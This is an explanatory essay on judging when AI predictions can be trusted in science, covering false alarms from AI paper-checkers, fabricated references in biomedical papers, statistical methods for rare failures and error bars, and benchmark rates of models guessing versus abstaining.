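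Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked one of them, Paul Torrey of the University of Virginia, to look at a few entries on papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on galaxy simulations. Larger galaxies contain more heavy elements, and astronomers estimate the amount from a galaxy's light with formulas called calibrations, which give different results. The AI objected that the simulations matched observations only because the comparison mixed calibrations for different periods of cosmic history. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and there was no error. The AI's proposed correction was barely readable and relied too heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he helped write one of the studies that criticise its claim.

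According to another entry, a 2018 method for spreading a supernova's momentum through the surrounding gas doesn't conserve momentum exactly, although its developers had claimed it does. A calculation can test this objection, whereas the first one depends on how close a match has to be.

Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own, and that people ended up fixing the AI's mistakes rather than the AI fixing theirs. The examples support his criticism of the headline number, but they are only a few entries, picked because one expert knew the papers, so they can't show what share of the 872 is wrong. Checking 100 entries chosen at random would give that share to within about 10 percentage points, though a specialist would have to spend time on each.

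### Audits that measured their false alarms

*To Err Is Human* (2025) did this kind of check on papers about machine learning. Human experts examined 316 mistakes reported by a checker built on GPT-5 and confirmed 83.2% of them. The researchers then ran the checker on 2,500 published papers, and it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes in each. If the same precision holds for all the papers, about 2,000 of the nearly 12,000 reported mistakes are false, and nobody knows which ones. The researchers had limited the checker to objective mistakes and excluded judgements about significance or clarity, which would have ruled out some disputes like the one over the galaxy simulations.

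Mathematics is an easier field for such checks because a reader can follow a proof and see where it fails. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. With so few reports, the result is still consistent at 95% confidence with a checker whose reported mistakes are real only 55% of the time. He checked only the reported mistakes, so the result doesn't show how many errors the AI missed.

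Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a benchmark of errors in studies that evaluate public policies. The best models' recall rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months, and the lowest price for reaching 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. But recall doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that reported an error in every paper would have perfect recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an earlier model to measure precision, the share of reported errors that are real. A journal editor therefore can't infer from the 99% how many of the newest model's warnings are correct. Warnings have become much cheaper to produce, but doubtful ones still need a specialist, as Torrey's review showed.

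### Fabricated references that nobody noticed

False alarms get noticed, but other failures enter the scientific record because nobody checks for them. Columbia University researchers used an automated system to check references in biomedical papers published since January 2023. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 4,046 of 97.1 million verified references were probably fake, and the rate rose twelvefold from 2023 through 2025.

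That is about one reference in 24,000, but papers cite dozens of sources and the rate has been climbing, so the share of papers affected is much higher. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that share, which is the figure that matters to a reader choosing a paper. Maxim Topaz, one of the Columbia researchers, told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and that many were probably honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked what an AI tool gave them. The journals' reviewers and editors also missed all of these references.

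Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, called the findings serious but wanted to know much more about the method, which the researchers had validated on 500 records. Their count also includes only a failure that a computer can look up, so it misses cases where an AI tool cites a real paper but misstates its result.

### When ideas outpace testing

When AI speeds up the earlier stages of research, testing and checking can become the bottleneck. If a laboratory uses AI to produce fifteen ideas a month but can test only ten, its backlog grows by five every month.

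Scientists' estimates of the time AI saves them are weak evidence of the real gain, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. A scientist who saved an hour on a literature review but unknowingly copied a fabricated reference into a paper would still report an hour saved.

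## How to judge whether rare failures rule out a use

A laboratory that can't check every prediction has to decide which ones to use unchecked. The failure rate alone isn't enough to decide this, because the harm from an error depends on how people use the prediction. The four examples below use invented numbers, and the first two use the same predictions, with the same errors.

Suppose a model scores 100,000 candidate materials. Their true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and higher is better. The model gets every score exactly right except for 100 random candidates, which it scores 5 points too high. Its failure rate is 0.1%, and its average error is only 0.005 points.

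### Screening with a cheap check

The laboratory runs a $10 check on every candidate with a predicted score above 2. With a perfect model, it would check about 2,275 candidates. With this model, it checks about 2,373, because nearly all of the 100 failures have predicted scores above 2. The laboratory wastes about $1,000 on the 98 extra checks but misses no candidate it should have checked. Checking all 100,000 candidates would have cost $1 million.

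Errors in the other direction are harder to notice because the laboratory never checks what it rejects. If the 100 failures were 5 points too low, about two good candidates would drop off the list. Losing two out of 2,275 hardly matters, but losing every good candidate of one kind might. That could happen to hydrogen compounds in a search that relied on the hydrogen-free ALIGNN. A small random sample of the rejects would probably miss this, so it makes more sense to check rejects from kinds that are scarce in the training data.

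The check also has to be independent of the data that trained the model, or an error in that data will pass both stages.

### Picking the best

Now suppose the laboratory skips the check and takes the 100 candidates with the highest predicted scores. About 90 of them are false picks. An ordinary candidate needs a true score of about 3.7 to make the list, and only about 10 in 100,000 score that high. A failure needs a true score of only −1.3, because the model adds 5 points, and 90% of candidates score at least that. The false picks have an average true score of about 0.2, barely better than a random choice, while the 100 candidates with the highest true scores average about 3.4.

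A shorter list or a larger pool makes the problem worse. All of the top ten would almost certainly be failures, since ten of the 100 failures should score above 6.2 and the best genuine candidate would probably score a little over 4. With a million candidates and the same 0.1% failure rate, there would be 1,000 failures, and they would fill practically all of the 100 places.

A random test set gives little warning of failures at the top of a ranked list. Among 1,000 random candidates, the developers would expect to see one failure. But ranking by predicted score puts the model's largest overestimates near the top along with the best candidates, so the top of the list has a different mix of cases from the whole list.

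The laboratory could still find the whole top 100 by checking the roughly 197 candidates with predicted scores above 3.09, the true cutoff for that group. The same failures are therefore tolerable if a check costs $10, but they rule out this use if each candidate goes straight into a year of development.

### Estimating an average

A scientist may care only about the average of a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts a quantity for 100,000 cases, and the true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3. If the model is exact on 99% of the cases and 10 units too high on the other 1%, the mean of its predictions is 50.1.

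Even an error of 0.1 can mislead a scientist who treats the predictions as measurements. The scientist would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 50.1 ± 0.02, which excludes the true mean, and more predictions would narrow the interval around the wrong value. This matters in a study looking for a difference of 0.1 between two groups if the model fails more often in one of them.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of real measurements to correct the estimate. The scientist measures n cases chosen at random, compares them with the model's predictions, and subtracts the average error:

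corrected mean = (mean of the N predictions) − (mean of prediction minus truth over the n labelled cases)

The 95% interval around it is

± 1.96 · √(σ²(error)/n + σ²(prediction)/N)

where σ²(error) is the variance of the prediction errors and σ²(prediction) is the variance of the predictions. The second term is small because predictions are cheap and N is large. The width of the interval therefore depends mostly on how much the errors vary, rather than on how much the quantity itself varies.

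With 1,000 labels in the example, about ten should be failures, the correction should be close to 0.1, and the interval is about ±0.06. Without the model, the same labels would give ±0.19, and it would take more than 8,000 labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The method makes no assumption about how the model works or how good it is. It does assume that the model didn't train on the labelled or unlabelled cases and that both come from the same mix, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some kinds of change in the mix.

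With 100 labels, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^100, or 37%. The measured error is then zero in every labelled case, so the correction is zero and the interval shrinks back to ±0.02 around 50.1. Over many repetitions, the supposed 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 63% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its guarantee for this simple interval holds as both samples grow large. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that are valid for small samples, but their intervals are wider. A scientist who uses the simple formula when errors are rare and large needs enough labels to see several failures.

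A poor model's predictions can add more noise than information, so *PPI++* (2023) improves the method by automatically choosing how much weight to give them, from none to full. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers cases where the scientist has to train the model on the same scarce labels used for the correction. In its comparison, the original method used half the labels for training and half for the correction, while cross-prediction made fuller use of all of them and produced narrower, more stable intervals. Neither improvement can correct for a kind of failure that never appears among the labels.

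### Warning of extremes

A city wants warnings of dangerous heat, which occurs on 10 days in 10,000. Each warning leads to precautions that cost $100,000 and prevent a $10 million loss if the heat comes.

| Forecaster | Days forecast correctly | Dangerous days caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 99.9% | 0 of 10 | $100 million |
| Warns on 30 days | 99.78% | 9 of 10 | $13 million |
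| Always warns | 0.1% | 10 of 10 | $1 billion |

Even the most accurate forecaster is useless if it misses the rare cases the forecast is meant to predict. But scoring forecasters only on dangerous days would favour one that always warns, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

The city can use these costs to choose a better score. A warning is worth issuing whenever the chance of dangerous heat is above 1% ($100,000 divided by $10 million). The city therefore needs to know whether dangerous heat occurs about 1% of the time when the model forecasts a 1% chance. A model that forecasts a 0.01% chance when the true chance is 1% could have an excellent average error and still leave the city unprepared.

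### How many clean tests are enough

Once developers know what failure rate a use can tolerate, they can calculate how many tests they need to show that a model meets it. A model that fails at rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If it passes them all, the upper 95% limit on p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) takes logarithms of both sides. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n.

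The textbook formula for a confidence interval breaks down when a test finds no failures. It estimates the uncertainty from the observed failure rate, so it gives an interval of 0 ± 0. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, uses this problem to introduce the 3/n rule. The interval in the 100-label example had zero width for the same reason.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
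|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 4,700,000 |

These numbers are large for laboratory measurements, and larger still for models that run on their own output, because one failure can spoil a whole run. For those models, it is easier to test complete runs. If 60 runs all finish without a failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such runs fail.

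The rule assumes independent tests, so 30,000 readings from one heatwave don't count as 30,000 tests. It also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of material, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test cases, and never fails on the others. The model has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure, and the conclusion that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases would be correct for that mix. If the laboratory then starts a project in which that material makes up 2% of the cases, the same model's failure rate rises to 2%, 200 times the limit.

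Ranking changes the mix of candidates in the same way, so no number of failure-free tests on random candidates can show that a top-100 list is reliable. The tests have to use candidates from the top of previous lists.

Testing a suspect kind of case directly often takes fewer tests than random sampling. Suppose that kind makes up one case in 1,000. To show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of such cases, a developer needs to test 300 of them without a failure. Random sampling would need about 300,000 cases to include that many.

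Choosing which cases to label also helps when estimating an average. Suppose that all the failures in the earlier example belong to a recognisable group that makes up 2% of the cases, and the model fails on half of that group. If the scientist labels 50 cases from the group and 50 from the rest, and weights each part's correction by its share of the cases, the interval is about ±0.03, half the width that 1,000 random labels gave. But this interval depends on the guess about where the failures are. Even if the 50 labels from the rest show no failures, they can't exclude a failure rate of nearly 6% there, which would move the mean by more than half a unit.

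### How often and how badly

The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on how often a model fails, but not on how large the failures can be. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, examined worst-case error in neural networks that run partly on simulated optical processors, which calculate with light. Such devices always differ slightly from their design. The researchers described these differences with 32 settings, such as the alignment of a lens, and let each vary within a tolerance.

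For each of 120 models, the researchers tested 1,000 random devices within the tolerances and then searched deliberately for a bad one. The search always found a device with a larger error, between 1.06 and 2.71 times that of the worst random device. On 24 of the models, they gave random sampling and the search the same number of trials, 16,256 each, and the search still found a larger error every time. For four models, they tested 100,000 random devices, and none came close to the error the search had found.

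For 11 of the 39 models of a simulated heat exchanger, the targeted search found a device with an error above 1% in the average pressure, while none of the 1,000 random devices had an error that large. Nuclear safety analysts often run 59 random cases and use the largest error as a limit, because they can be 95% confident that it exceeds the error in 95% of all possible cases. The targeted search found an error above that limit for all 39 models.

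The researchers simulated the devices, which nobody has built, using tolerances they chose as representative. The largest error they found is only a lower bound on the worst case, since a better search might find a larger one. They estimate that at most 0.37% of random devices would reach the error they found. A manufacturer might accept that rate in a cheap sensor but not in a reactor control system. People who search for the best candidate have more reason to worry about the worst case, because their search selects high predictions whether they come from good candidates or from large errors.

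### Error bars that hold on average

So far, the model has attached the same confidence to every prediction. If it could mark its doubtful predictions, a scientist could check only those. In the top-100 illustration, suppose a warning flags 90 of the 100 failures and 1% of the ordinary candidates, and the laboratory drops everything flagged. About 10 of the top 100 would then be false instead of 90.

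Conformal prediction is a simple way to put error bars on a model's predictions. The developer sets aside some labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on, say 999, and sorts the model's errors on them by size. For 90% error bars, the developer takes the 900th smallest error, q, and reports every new prediction as plus or minus q. If a new case comes from the same mix, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

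*Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026), a study of nuclear data, notes that the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 1% of cases are of a rare kind, the error bars can miss the true value in all of those, contain it in 90.9% of the rest, and still reach 90% coverage overall. A scientist who works only on the rare kind would then have error bars that are labeled 90% but never contain the true value.

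The nuclear-data study describes a partial remedy, which is to make the error bars wider for predictions estimated to be harder. Disagreement among several copies of a model is one estimate of difficulty, though it would have given little warning of the errors on Hurricane Lee. Another remedy is to calibrate each kind of case separately, which gives a guarantee for each kind. This requires knowing that the kind exists and having at least 9 labelled cases of it for 90% error bars, or at least 99 for 99% error bars.

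Other methods derive the error bars from the network itself. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, start from the fact that many slightly different parameter values would fit the training data about equally well. Their method works in four steps:

- Find a few directions in which the network's loss rises most sharply as its parameters change together.
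- Calculate how far the parameters could plausibly move along each direction.
- Draw random parameter values within that range and run the network with each set.
- Use the spread of the outputs as the error bar, adding directions until the 90% error bars cover 90% of a set of held-out cases.

The result depends heavily on the second step. The variance along a direction is 1/(βλ + 1/σ₀²), where λ is how sharply the loss curves along it, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and β is the weight given to the data. In the standard statistical treatment, β grows with the number of training examples, so the error bars along these directions shrink as data accumulates, even if the model has not become more reliable. Edeling and Coveney instead use a β that doesn't grow with the data.

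One experiment compared both versions on a network with about a million parameters that predicts the strength of concrete from its recipe, using 1,030 measured samples. With the paper's scaling, three directions were enough for the 90% error bars to cover 90% of the held-out samples. With the standard scaling, the error bars covered only about 60% even with 50 directions.

That is a large difference, but the 103 held-out samples can't serve as an independent test of the 90% figure, because the researchers added directions until they reached 90% on those samples. The figure is also an average over all kinds of concrete. The scaling that worked for concrete disrupted another network, which writes the structures of molecules as text. When the method varied three directions, the share of that network's output that described valid molecules fell from 87% to 44%, while the standard scaling left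 it almost unchanged.

In *How Science Works*, the science writer Roger Highfield (2026), who has written with Coveney, calls the method a narrow but important step. He notes that nobody has yet shown that it detects a chatbot's false statements.

### Models that guess and models that abstain

Language models can decline to answer, and they vary widely in how often they do. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

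Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

These rates are easy to misread, because they leave out the questions that the model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The two together show what would happen to 1,000 questions (the figures are approximate, since the published ones are rounded):

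| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Wrong share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 13% |

When Claude Fable 5.2 can't answer a question correctly, it guesses more than half the time, slightly more often than Opus 5.5 does. But it can answer more questions correctly, so it has fewer questions to guess on, and a smaller share of its answers is wrong.

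The best model, and how cautious it should be, depends on whether the user checks its answers before using them. Someone who looks up every answer loses little from a wrong one and gains most from Fable 5.2, which gets 790 right. Someone who copies the answers unchecked into a database would do better with Gemini 4 Argon, which leaves half the entries empty but gets only about 20 wrong.

The test's questions are deliberately hard, and its current version drops those that most models had learned to answer. A chemist asking about common solvents should see far fewer errors than the table shows, and one asking about obscure compounds might see more. The benchmark is therefore more useful for finding which model guesses most than for estimating the error rate in a particular laboratory.

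### Questions to ask before relying on a model

A scientist can answer most of these without any access to the model's design or training code.

- What happens to a wrong prediction? If a cheap and independent check follows, a high failure rate may be tolerable. If the prediction goes straight into a publication, a treatment or a warning, it may not be.
- Will I use all the predictions or only the highest ones? For a ranked list, ask for the share of past top picks that turned out to be right.
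- Do the errors on the rare cases go in one direction? If so, they can bias an average or a comparison between two groups.
- Which kinds of case do I care about, and how many independent tests of each has anyone run? Divide 3 by that number, not by the size of the whole test set.
- How do my cases differ from the tested ones? Differences in the hospital, instrument, climate or chemical family can each make a clean test record irrelevant.
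- Has anyone checked the error bars or confidence scores on the rare kinds separately? Some protein-structure models gave high confidence to badly misplaced molecules.
- Can I afford to measure a random sample of my own cases? A few hundred measurements will reveal common failures and correct an average. For failures rarer than about one in a hundred, choose some of the cases from the kinds most likely to go wrong.
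- How would I find out that the model had failed? Weather forecasters learn within days, but a chemist who discards a good compound on a model's advice may never know.
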